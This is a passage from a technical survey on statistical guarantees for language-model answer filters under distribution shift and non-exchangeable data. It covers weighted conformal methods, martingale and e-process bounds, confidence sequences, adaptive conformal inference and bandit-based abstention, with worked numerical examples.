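Here dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the whole sequence and the same sequence with the new question and calibration question i swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is 0 and the full guarantee holds. With estimated density ratios, however, errors in the weights can reduce coverage even if there was no shift.

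Call a question together with its graded answer an item. For independent questions, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of item i and the new item. If this distance is 0.05 for each of 99 independent, equally weighted calibration questions, the loss is at most 2 × 99 × 0.05/100 = 0.099, so a 90% guarantee falls to about 80%.

If those 99 questions all come from one distribution, a simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. Coverage would be at least 90% if the new question came from that distribution too, and changing the distribution of one item by 0.05 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05, so the company could claim 85%. The bound of Barber and colleagues is more useful when the calibration questions also come from different distributions. Their example is a long sequence of yes-or-no outcomes in which the probability of yes alternates between 0.5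 + ε and 0.5 − ε. The alternation becomes obvious over time, so no exchangeable sequence closely resembles this one, but the loss of coverage is at most 4ε.

Gradual drift is the more practical case. If the distribution moves by at most ε with each question, and the weights shrink by a factor ρ for each step into the past, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, that is 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss is at most ρᵏ once the company has graded k more questions, which is about 5 points for k = 300. With a smaller ρ, older questions lose weight faster, but fewer questions have much weight, so the threshold is less stable. Setting all weights to 0 removes the loss entirely but leaves no usable threshold.

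Barber and colleagues tested decaying weights (ρ = 0.99) on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting transfers between two states. At a 90% target, coverage was 85.2% with equal weights and 89.0% with decaying ones. When they shuffled the same data to remove the drift, both versions came close to 90%. These results and the bound help explain why conformal methods often work tolerably on data that aren't exchangeable, since small departures from exchangeability cause only small losses of coverage.

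Turning the bound into a certificate is much harder because the distances are unknown. They depend on the grades of deployment answers as well as the wording of the questions, and Lin and colleagues point out that those grades are missing. Guessing the distances from the question mix can make the guarantee far too pessimistic. The 80/20 and 40/60 mixes are 0.4 apart, so the formula guarantees only about 11% coverage, whereas the filter in the example reached about 80%. The bound also holds with distances between sequences of scores, which are never larger than those between the full data and may be much smaller. However, estimating these distances also requires graded deployment answers.

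Ulmer and colleagues (2024) were early to apply this approach to language models. As the model generates text, their method gives more weight to calibration examples close to the current one. It works on the next token, a word or part of a word, and a guarantee for each token doesn't guarantee that the finished answer is true. Lin and colleagues describe the method's weights as heuristic. A finite-sample inequality bounds the loss in coverage, but the bound depends on unknown distances, so it doesn't give a number that a company could quote. Weights computed from the data also need a more complicated version of the bound than weights fixed beforehand.

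### Following the mix as it changes

A classifier trained once on last month's questions becomes outdated when a news event changes what people ask. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the claim filter to a stream of questions whose mix keeps changing. The company grades one calibration set at the start and no deployment answers. At each step, the method updates its estimate of the density ratio, reweights the calibration answers and computes a new threshold. It runs several estimators over time windows of different lengths, because short windows adapt faster to sudden change and long ones are more accurate when little is changing.

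*CoFact* treats the question and the model's answer together as the input. The covariate-shift assumption is then that a given answer to a given question is as likely to be true as before. This is easier to accept than the version for questions alone, and it could even hold after a change of model, because a false birth year is false whichever model wrote it. But the density ratio is harder to estimate, because it must now account for changes in the answers as well as the questions. If the new model makes mistakes that the old one never made, the calibration set contains no examples of them to reweight.

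If the filter used the true ratio at every step, it would leave a false claim in each new answer with probability at most α, for any calibration set size. For estimated ratios, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. They bound the gap between α and the share of answers with a false claim, averaged over all steps so far, and the bound shrinks to zero as the number of steps and calibration answers grows. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic and applies only to the average over time. A service that made no errors on 900 questions and then failed on the next 100 would have an average error rate of 10%. The analysis also requires the ratio to stay below a fixed limit and to have the logistic form that the estimator uses.

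Hu and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, questions built from Wikidata, and WildChat+, a new collection of real users' prompts with graded answers. They report that when the distribution of questions shifted, the method kept to its factuality targets better than methods that assume exchangeability. The real prompts are useful because much of the evidence on distribution shift comes from shifts that researchers created. Other methods adjust the threshold after each graded answer, so they need no model of the shift, but users of a factual service rarely grade answers.

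### A separate threshold for each known source

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for each known source of questions, much as the company could for its two topics, and doesn't use density ratios. The system gives each decision a risk score and abstains if the score is above the threshold. Its models choose among fixed options, such as where to route a customer's message, so the results don't directly cover free-text answers.

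To set a threshold, the method splits a source's graded questions in half. It fits the risk score and proposes thresholds on the first half. It then tests those thresholds on the second half, from strict to permissive, computing a 90% upper confidence bound on selective risk for each, and stops at the first threshold whose bound isn't below the target. If later questions come from the same source, selective risk stays within the target with probability at least 0.9, at any sample size. Saeed and colleagues state the condition as exchangeability, but their binomial bound also requires the questions to be independent. The method avoids estimating a density ratio, but it needs graded questions from every source and gives no guarantee for a source the system hasn't seen.

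They tested two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on unseen sources. Each model was trained three times and evaluated on nine shifted test sets, for 27 tests per model. With a 10% target for selective risk, the smaller model answered 33.3% of questions with an average risk of 5.2%, and the larger one answered 60.1% with an average risk of 6.2%. Both averages are within the target, but the smaller model exceeded it in 4 tests and the larger in 6. The tests share questions, so these counts are only descriptive. With a 5% target, no test exceeded the target because the system abstained on almost every question.

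The choice of risk score made a large difference for the smaller model. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for each score on data from several sources. With the model's highest option probability as the score, the thresholds broke the 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, they broke it in 5. For the larger model, the counts were 5 and 3. On two of the shifted sets, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions, so no threshold could have helped much.

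*SHIFT-JEV* also checks whether a question resembles one of the known sources and, if not, switches to a more cautious threshold. This check changed very little. Applying the stricter of two thresholds to every question did better, with 3 and 2 violations, but the larger model's answer rate fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. Saeed and colleagues found the stricter-threshold rule only after looking at the results and say it still needs confirmation.

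### Rejecting unfamiliar questions

If the company can't correct for a shift, it could try to decline questions unlike those it calibrated on. SConU (2025), short for selective conformal uncertainty, does this with a conformal p-value. The system computes an uncertainty score for the new question and ranks it among the calibration scores. With 99 calibration questions, if only 3 have scores at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/100 = 0.04, and a test at the 5% level rejects the question. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it.

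That 5% limits false alarms, not the number of unsuitable questions that pass the test. Exchangeability makes the p-values uniform, but they can be uniform in many other situations too. Suppose a new group of users asks about a subject on which the model has learned a popular myth. The model answers confidently, its uncertainty scores look just like the calibration scores, and the test passes about 95% of the questions even if half the answers are wrong.

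The experiments with *SHIFT-JEV* contain this kind of failure. Some knowledge questions resembled the calibration data, and the models got them wrong with high confidence. A score based only on distance to familiar questions was nearly useless for finding errors. It ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 54% of the time for the smaller model and 50% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. The changes a test can detect also depend on what it measures. When the frequencies of the correct options changed, detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed the change, while one that counted the model's chosen options detected it in 95% to 99% of cases.

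Rejecting questions also affects the guarantee for those that remain. If the data are exchangeable, at most 10% of all questions both pass the test and end in failure, but as few as 95% of questions pass. Among those that pass, the failure rate could be as high as 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%. The company can easily make this small correction. It has no such correction for shifts that the test can't detect, and Barber and colleagues leave open whether one can tell from the data that coverage is likely to hold.

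## Conditioning on the past: certificates for a running stream

All the certificates so far compare new questions with a calibration set, so they need an assumption about how the two are related. A company that keeps grading answers while its service runs can drop that assumption if it limits its claim to the questions it has received. Each question may then depend on everything before it, including the model's mistakes.

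The history before round i consists of all earlier questions, answers and grades, and any model updates made by then. The conditional risk pᵢ is the probability, given that history, that answer i will be wrong. The company never observes this probability directly. If wrong answers prompt follow-up questions that the model often gets wrong too, conditional risk rises after each mistake.

As before, Xᵢ is 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Given any history, the expected value of pᵢ − Xᵢ is zero. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. Every martingale is also a supermartingale, which requires only that the expected next value be no larger than the present one.

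The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a sum can stray from zero:

P(average of the pᵢ − observed rate ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The proof follows Hoeffding's until the step that needs independence. There, it removes the rounds from the expected value of exp(s·Σ(pᵢ − Xᵢ)) one at a time, starting with the last, instead of splitting it into a product of separate expectations. Given the history before round n, the factors for the earlier rounds are known, and the factor for round n has an expected value of at most exp(s²/8). The same step then removes round n − 1, and so on back to the first. The bound is again exp(ns²/8), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

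With 80 errors in 1,000 graded answers, the margin is again 0.039 and the upper bound 0.119, at 95% confidence, but the bound now applies to the average conditional risk over the 1,000 rounds that occurred. A common textbook version of the inequality allows each difference to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which doubles the margin to 0.077. The sharper version is possible because, once the history is known, pᵢ − Xᵢ has only two possible values, 1 apart.

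Dependence does not widen the margin here, although the example with 50 articles needed a margin of 0.17. Suppose again that the model gets either all 20 questions on an article right or all 20 wrong, and that it fails on 12% of articles. The first question on each article has a conditional risk of 12%. Once the company has graded it, the other 19 have a conditional risk of 0 or 1. If 3 of the 50 articles go wrong, the observed error rate is 6%, and the average conditional risk is (50 × 0.12 + 3 × 19)/1,000 = 6.3%. That is well within the upper bound of 9.9%, but a question on a new article still has a 12% chance of a wrong answer.

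A more detailed history narrows the claim further. If the history includes the new question, and the model always gives the same answer to it, then each conditional risk is 0 or 1 and their average is the observed error rate. The bound is true, but it adds nothing to what the company already knows from its grades.

The inequality doesn't limit the risk of question 1,001, because the average can be low despite a recent run of failures. To bound that risk, the company needs an assumption that links future risk to past risk. If conditional risk never rises, the next question's risk is at most the average so far. If it changes by at most ε per round, the next question's risk exceeds the average by at most ε(n + 1)/2. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this adds about 0.05, raising the bound to 0.169. Grading past answers can't confirm that such an assumption will hold in future rounds.

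### Betting against a high error rate

Like Hoeffding's bound, the Azuma-Hoeffding bound applies only at a sample size chosen in advance. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, teams tend instead to watch a dashboard and stop as soon as the results look good.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives a bound that holds across all rounds at once. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose we freeze the supermartingale the first time it reaches 1/α. Its expected value still can't exceed 1. If it reached 1/α with probability greater than α, its expected value would be greater than α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible.

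This leads to a test that *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) explains in terms of gambling. A gambler repeatedly stakes part of their money against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence against it.

Suppose the company wants to show that its selective risk is below 10%. Its null hypothesis is that the conditional risk of an answered question is at least 10% at every round. It starts with evidence of 1 and, after grading each answered question, multiplies the evidence by 1 − λ(X − 0.1), where λ is the stake and X is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With λ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the conditional risk is r, the expected factor is 1 − 0.5(r − 0.1), which is at most 1 when r is at least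 10%. The evidence is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale under the null hypothesis, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

A run of 62 right answers is enough to reach 20, because 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. Each error raises the number of right answers needed by about 12. With five errors, the company needs 123 right answers, or 128 answers in total.

The running evidence is an e-process, meaning that under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the company stops. The company can check it after every grade, stop when it reaches 20, or continue past the planned end of the study, because no stopping rule makes unfavorable bets profitable on average. The questions don't have to be independent, because the argument uses only the risk at each round given the past.

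The company must choose each stake before it sees the next grade, but it can base the choice on all earlier grades. A poor choice slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. The largest stake allowed here is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. At that stake, the evidence reaches 20 after 29 right answers in a row, which is also how many a fixed-size test at the 5% level needs, but a single error reduces the evidence to zero permanently.

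With a smaller stake, each error reduces the evidence less, but each correct answer also adds less. With a stake of 0.5, the evidence grows in the long run only if the true risk is below about 7.5%. At a constant risk of 8%, it drifts toward zero, and the company may never reach 20 even though it meets its target. With a stake of 0.2, the company would reach 20 after about 1,300 answers on average at that risk, but it would need 152 answers even if all were correct. For a known risk r, the best stake is (0.1 − r)/(0.1 × 0.9), which is 0.56 at a risk of 5% and 0.22 at 8%.

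*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checked a test of this kind by simulating 8,000 streams of 500 missions, with the agent's success rate fixed at exactly 80%, the edge of the null hypothesis. For each of six stakes, it counted the streams in which the evidence ever reached 20. The highest share for any stake was 4.71%, just under the 5% limit. Because the success rate never changed, the simulation checks the software more than it tests how well the method works under dependence.

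Ville's inequality also bounds only the probability of falsely rejecting the tested hypothesis. Lee, Han and Kim use e-processes to decide when a model can stop reasoning. Their bound limits false alarms about a signal, such as the answer's stability, but not the chance that the answer is wrong. *CITE* (2026) applies e-processes to repeated samples of one answer.

### A separate bet for each threshold

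*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses these bets to decide which answers a model may release. In its running example, a hospital updates its own medical model every week on new cases. A contract limits failures to 5% of released answers, and a rule-based checker grades each answer on points such as dosage. Because the updates depend on earlier grades, the answers are not exchangeable.

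Each answer gets an uncertainty score based on how often five sampled answers agree. The method considers 15 thresholds for this score and keeps separate evidence for each one. For an error limit α, an answer changes the evidence for a threshold through a gated increment:

| What the threshold would do with the answer | Increment | Factor with α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | 0 | 1 |
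| Release it, and it is right | −α | 1.05 |
| Release it, and it is wrong | 1 − α | 0.55 |

The gate is the rule that withheld answers leave the evidence unchanged. Because of this rule, the procedure tests selective risk instead of the overall error rate.

Because the method tests fifteen thresholds, each one has to clear a higher bar, which is 2 × 15/δ in the simplest version. With δ = 0.05 this is 600 instead of 20, and an unbroken run of right answers at a stake of 0.5 would have to last 132 answers instead of 62. The method sets its stakes from each threshold's record so far. It releases answers using the most permissive certified threshold, and releases nothing until it has certified one.

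The checker must also grade withheld answers. If it graded only released ones, it would gather no new evidence about more permissive thresholds, and the system could never move to them. Grading withheld answers costs the hospital almost nothing because its checker is automatic. A company that pays people to grade would have to pay them even for answers the system withholds. It could instead grade each answer with a fixed probability π and multiply the increments of graded answers by 1/π. Khosravi and Huo prove that the evidence remains valid if the stakes are small enough, although the expected wait for a certificate may grow by a factor of up to 1/π.

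The first test replayed graded answers from eight benchmarks in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and none of the 480 runs exceeded its error limit. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. With a limit of 20%, the method released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. A fixed threshold from conformal factuality released only 8.0%. A weighted conformal method based on the work of Barber and colleagues released more, but exceeded the limit in 142 of the 480 runs.

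The next experiment fine-tuned models while they were answering. It covered 10,300 rounds across five model-benchmark pairs, with 20 runs for each pair. Again no run exceeded its limit, and the method released at least half of the answers for every pair. The limits were generous, from 15% to 40%, because the models failed on 19% to 50% of questions. Khosravi and Huo also lengthened the streams by repeating the same items in shuffled order, which weakens any trend over time.

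Finally, they arranged benchmark answers in 16 adversarial orders. No run exceeded its limit, but the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 orders. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes it as the only method that stayed within the limit and kept releasing answers in every test. The reported average risk of 3.2% counts those nine orders as zero, so the average over the other seven was about 7%. Releasing nothing is still better than exceeding the limit, and three conformal methods with fixed thresholds released nothing about as often yet exceeded the limit in 4 to 7 of the orders.

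### What rejecting the null hypothesis shows

For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that risk is at or above the limit at every round. Rejecting it shows only that risk was below the limit at some round. Suppose a threshold would release 132 right answers in a row, and then an update to the model raises the threshold's risk to 30%. With a bar of 600 and a stake of 0.5, the test certifies the threshold at the 132nd answer. The rejection is correct because the null hypothesis was false. But in the simplest version of the method, certificates are permanent, so the system would keep releasing answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

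To exclude this case, Khosravi and Huo assume that the most permissive safe threshold never moves down, so a threshold stays safe once it becomes safe, and that a more permissive threshold never has a lower risk than a stricter one. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of wrong answers among N released ones stays below α plus a margin at every round simultaneously. The margin shrinks roughly like 1/√N, but the theorem doesn't specify its constants. The first assumption links the future to the past, which the Azuma-Hoeffding bound doesn't do.

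Khosravi and Huo's data give this assumption little support. During eight rounds of fine-tuning on math problems, their estimate of the safe threshold dropped three times. Each round had only 100 problems, so some of the drops may be noise. They also prove results that tolerate a bounded amount of deterioration, and argue that these results apply to this run because the increases in risk added up to only about 0.40. But eight rounds are too few to show that the total would stay bounded, and 0.40 is as large as the error limit in that experiment.

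The method limits the damage by restarting at scheduled times, when it deletes all its evidence and revokes every certificate. Each period gets a smaller share of δ than the one before, so that the shares never add up to more than δ. With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the bar is about 493 in the first period and 49,000 in the tenth. At a stake of 0.5, the number of consecutive right answers needed for a certificate grows from 128 to 222.

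Khosravi and Huo estimate that a restart uses up 100 to 400 rounds, and they suggest restarting every 200 to 500 rounds if the model changes quickly. A system on that schedule could spend much of its time withholding every answer. The assumption also has to hold between restarts, so a model update during that time can still leave an unsafe threshold in use until the next restart.

### Intervals for the running average

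The company could estimate its risk instead of testing it. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each grade, with a stated probability that they all contain their targets. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary intervals by where "for all t" appears. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing its target at each sample size separately. A 95% confidence sequence puts "for all t" inside the probability statement, so the chance of even one miss across all rounds is at most 5%.

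Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct such intervals for the average conditional expected value so far. For right-or-wrong grades, this is the average conditional risk from the Azuma-Hoeffding bound. The method requires neither independence nor a common error rate. After t grades, the simplest version gives

observed rate ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t).

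With α = 0.05, the margin is 0.065 after 1,000 answers and 0.021 after 10,000. The two-sided Hoeffding margins, each valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, are 0.043 and 0.014. Allowing checks at any time therefore widens the interval by about half. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity is essential, and offer tighter ones that take more computation. One of them is at most twice as wide as a standard fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

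A confidence sequence would eventually reveal the failure that a permanent certificate does not detect. Suppose again that the system releases 132 right answers and its risk then jumps to 30%. If errors occur at that rate, the lower end of the interval rises above 10% about 270 answers after the change. By answer 1,000, the observed error rate is about 26%, and the interval runs from about 19% to 33%.

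A longer good record delays the alarm. If 10,000 answers with a 5% error rate came before the jump to 30%, the running average would take another 2,500 answers to reach 10%, and the lower end of the interval would take longer. The company could start a new sequence each month, but the intervals would then be wider at the start of every month. Computing an interval also doesn't change the system's behavior, whereas regret-based methods adjust the threshold after each grade to control the long-run error rate.

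### Randomness from the evaluator

The bounds in this section have so far treated the users' questions and the model's answers as random. The evaluator can supply the randomness instead. Suppose the company logged 100,000 answers last month, picks 1,000 of them uniformly at random and finds 80 errors. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement, so 0.119 is a 95% upper bound on the error rate of the whole month's answers. The bound holds even if users asked long chains of follow-up questions or copied each other's prompts, because the 100,000 answers are already fixed and only the company's draw is random.

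*CELEUS* develops this idea into a method that can sample non-uniformly and stop at any time. It grades one item at a time from a fixed pool. A smaller model predicts the error on every item beforehand, and the method favors items whose predictions are likely to be far off. This would normally bias the result, so the method weights each grade by the inverse of the item's selection probability.

Take a pool of 1,000 ungraded answers for which the smaller model's predicted error probabilities add up to 60. The starting estimate of the error rate is 0.06. The method then draws an answer that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection and a predicted error probability of 0.1, and the answer turns out to be wrong. The correction is

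(1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 1/500) = 0.45,

which gives a signal of 0.51 for this round. Had the answer been right, the correction would have been −0.05 and the signal 0.01.

Each signal is very noisy, but its expected value is exactly the pool's error rate. An item with selection probability q contributes its prediction error divided by 1,000q only when it is selected, so q cancels in expectation and the corrections offset the smaller model's errors on average. Poor predictions therefore widen the interval but don't bias it. The method may use all earlier grades to set the selection probabilities, as long as every remaining item keeps a minimum chance of selection.

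To turn the signals into an interval, *CELEUS* runs a separate bet against every candidate value of the pool's error rate and discards a candidate once the evidence against it reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever discarding the true value is at most α, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

The experiments measured how many grades it took to get an interval of width 0.05 on three large benchmarks.

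| Benchmark | Pool size | Ordinary betting | *CELEUS* without the smaller model | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer grades than ordinary betting with uniform sampling. Most of the saving remained when *CELEUS* drew items uniformly and without the smaller model, so how it combines known grades with the rest of the pool seems to matter more than how it selects items. All three benchmarks have short answers from a fixed list. Errors in long factual answers may be harder for a small model to predict, which would reduce the part of the saving that depends on that model.

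*CELEUS* also compared its coverage with that of Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups similar questions and revises the groups as grades come in. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true error rate 16.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped, above the promised limit of 5%. The intervals from *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time.

To extend its claim from a pool of i.i.d. questions to the population, *CELEUS* splits its 5% error budget between the sampling and this extension. For a pool of 1,000, the extension adds 0.047 to each side of the interval, or 0.094 in total, so the interval would be wider than 0.05 even if the company graded every question. A width of 0.05 is possible only with a pool of at least 3,506 questions. For the MMLU pool, the extension adds less than 0.01 in total. If the questions aren't i.i.d., the extension requires a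 different bound, suited to how the questions depend on one another.

The same distinction applies when the evaluator checks answers as they arrive. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge every item and randomly selects some for people to grade, with a higher probability when the human grade is hard to predict. Weighting each human grade by the inverse of its selection probability removes the bias from this selective auditing, even if the language models judge badly. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the method needed about 870 human grades for an interval of width 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

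But Gao and colleagues want to estimate an average over a population, so they still assume that the items are i.i.d. If the questions drifted, the expected value of each weighted grade would still be the conditional risk in that round. A confidence sequence for the running average could use those grades, but it would again cover only the questions that have already arrived.

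## Arbitrary question sequences: guarantees on the long-run error rate

A confidence sequence only measures the error rate. If a grade arrives soon after each answer, the company can also use it to adjust the threshold, making it stricter after an error and slightly looser after a success. This rule can keep the long-run error rate near a target on any sequence of questions, even one designed to defeat it.

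The guarantee has to be on the long-run error rate. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee for the next question is impossible on arbitrary sequences, unless the method returns every possible answer. For the claim filter, this would mean deleting every claim. The average error rate over time can still be guaranteed, because the service can make up for past errors by being more cautious later.

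### Adjusting the error level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the usual conformal threshold but let the error level α that sets it change over time. The target stays at α. In round t the method uses a working level αₜ, and afterwards it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is a step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore stays put only if there are nine successes for every error.

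In the claim filter, a level of 0.1 sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration cutoffs, and a level of 0.05 sets it at the 95th. If the level falls below 0, the filter deletes every claim, and the empty answer counts as a success.

Adding up the updates from round 1 to round T gives a telescoping sum, in which all the levels between the first and the last cancel:

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of errors), with t = T.

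The gap between the observed error rate and the target is therefore (α₁ − final level)/(γT), so it can only be large if the level has moved a long way. But the level can't go far below 0, because there the method makes no errors and the level rises again. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level never drops below −γ. In the original version for prediction sets, a level above 1 produces an empty set, which is always wrong, so the level never exceeds 1 + γ either. Gibbs and Candès conclude that

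|observed error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound holds with certainty for every sequence, so it needs no confidence level. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000. The bound at 1,000 rounds is hardly useful because it allows an error rate of up to 28%.

However, the 0.181 bound is that large only because it also covers error rates below the target. The level can rise from 0.1 to 1.005, but it can only fall from 0.1 to −0.005. The error rate can therefore exceed the target by at most 0.105/(0.005 × 1,000) = 0.021 after 1,000 rounds, and by at most 0.0021 after 10,000. However long the service runs, it never makes more than 21 errors beyond its 10% allowance. This limit on excess errors also holds for the claim filter, which can't force an error but can always avoid one by returning an empty answer.

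A larger step size tightens the limit on excess errors but makes the output less stable. With γ = 0.05, the service can make at most 3 excess errors, though three errors in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below zero, which empties the next answer. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow shifts in their data.

They tested the method on daily stock volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. In the election test, they ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive. Coverage, here the probability that an interval contains the true vote total, fell well below 90% at the time-zone changes when the level was fixed, but stayed close to 90% throughout when the level was adaptive. In the stock test, coverage over 500-day windows varied about as much as it would if each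 interval independently had a 90% chance of containing the true value. When they used a score that didn't adjust for current volatility, coverage in these windows strayed much further from 90%, although the long-run guarantee was the same. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the one exchangeability supports.

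### The cost when nothing has changed

Suppose the questions are i.i.d. and a fixed threshold has an error rate of exactly 10%. Over 10,000 questions, its number of errors has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so about a quarter of the time it makes over 21 more errors than the expected 1,000. Adaptive conformal inference never exceeds 1,000 errors by more than 21, so it must sometimes depart from the ideal threshold just to offset bad luck.

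Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) calculate how large these departures have to be in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They require the gap between the observed error rate and the target to shrink at least as fast as a constant times T^(−β) on every sequence. If β is at most 1/2, a method can meet this requirement and still follow the ideal threshold on i.i.d. data about as closely as split conformal prediction does. The expected number of rounds on which the method and the ideal threshold treat an outcome differently then grows like √T. With a larger β, this number must grow like T^β. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, so it continues to differ from the ideal threshold on a fixed share of all rounds.

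Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible growth rate by using the ordinary conformal threshold until the next outcome could break the limit. Their method then returns every possible answer to force a success, or an empty set to force an error. A company that answers factual questions has no reason to force errors, so it can cap only the excess errors. When the upper and lower limits differ, the looser one determines the growth rate, so the company can keep a tight cap without faster growth in disagreement.

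### Nine empty answers and a false one

A service can meet a long-run error target and still be useless on every question. Suppose an update breaks the model, so that every biography it writes contains a false claim with a confidence score above all the calibration cutoffs. Errors lower the level until it is below zero, and the filter then publishes empty answers. Each empty answer counts as a success and raises the level by 0.0005. After about nine of them, the level is back at zero and the filter publishes some claims, at least one of which is false. That error lowers the level by 0.0045, and the cycle repeats.

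A system can meet a guaranteed long-run error rate of 10% by giving nine in ten users an empty answer and the tenth a false one. The guarantee counts errors as a share of all rounds, including those with empty answers. Selective risk, the error rate among answers with any content, is 100%.

A procedure can produce this pattern without looking at the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one as a baseline, called the "Trivial Predictor". At a 90% target, it returns the set of all possible answers nine times in a row, then an empty set once, and repeats. Its coverage is exactly 90% at the end of each cycle.

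Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, use regret to rule out such procedures. Regret is the total loss of the thresholds a method used, minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. In their example, thresholds range from 0 to D, and the correct threshold is D/2 on every round. The loss is 0.1 per unit for a threshold that is too high and 0.9 per unit for one that is too low. Setting the threshold to D on 90% of rounds and to 0 on the rest gives an average loss of 0.09D per round, whereas D/2 gives zero loss. The regret of this trivial method therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A method that learns should have sublinear regret, which means its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

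However, low regret doesn't guarantee the right error rate. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that such regret measures often lack a direct connection to the usual coverage targets. To get a certificate from regret, the company needs a loss for which low regret implies few errors among the answered questions.

### Learning a threshold from thumbs up and thumbs down

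Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, construct such a loss. Their method, ExAUL, either shows the user a language model's answer or says "I don't know". It learns from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of the answers they receive. When it abstains, it gets no rating, so it can't learn whether the withheld answer was right.

This makes the task a bandit problem. In the standard version, a gambler chooses one of several slot machines, called "arms", on each round and sees only what that machine pays. In ExAUL, the arms are thresholds for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the experiments use 1,000 of them. On each round, the method draws a threshold at random, with a higher probability for thresholds whose estimated loss so far is low. It publishes the answer if the answer's confidence score is at least as high as the threshold.

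The loss combines errors and abstentions into one number. For a target α and a weight λ on errors, it takes three values, shown here for α = 5% and λ = √30,000, the setting for a stream of 30,000 questions.

| Outcome | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain | (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) | 0.055 |
| Publish a wrong answer | λ/(1 + λ) | 0.994 |

Publishing an answer has a lower expected loss than abstaining if the chance of an error is below α + 1/λ, here about 5.6%. It is therefore better to answer whenever the risk is near or below the target.

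A standard bandit algorithm would update only the threshold it drew, which wastes information. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8 and the method drew a threshold of 0.4, so it publishes the answer and the user clicks thumbs down. The method would have published the same answer with any threshold up to 0.8, so it can compute the loss for all of them. If it had drawn a threshold above 0.8, such as 0.9, it would have abstained. It could then compute the loss for every threshold above 0.8, but not for the others.

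The method therefore updates low thresholds only on some rounds, and corrects for this by dividing each loss by the probability of observing it plus a small constant, which limits extreme values. If thresholds up to 0.8 have a combined probability of 0.25, a wrong answer counts as a loss of about 3.9 for each of them instead of 0.994. Lee, Jung and Park call this sharing of feedback "unlocking". It lowers the regret bound from order √(TH ln H) to order √(T ln H), where H is the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 rounds, the bound for ExAUL is about 2,070. The bound for the standard algorithm is above 40,000, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 30,000 when each loss is at most 1.

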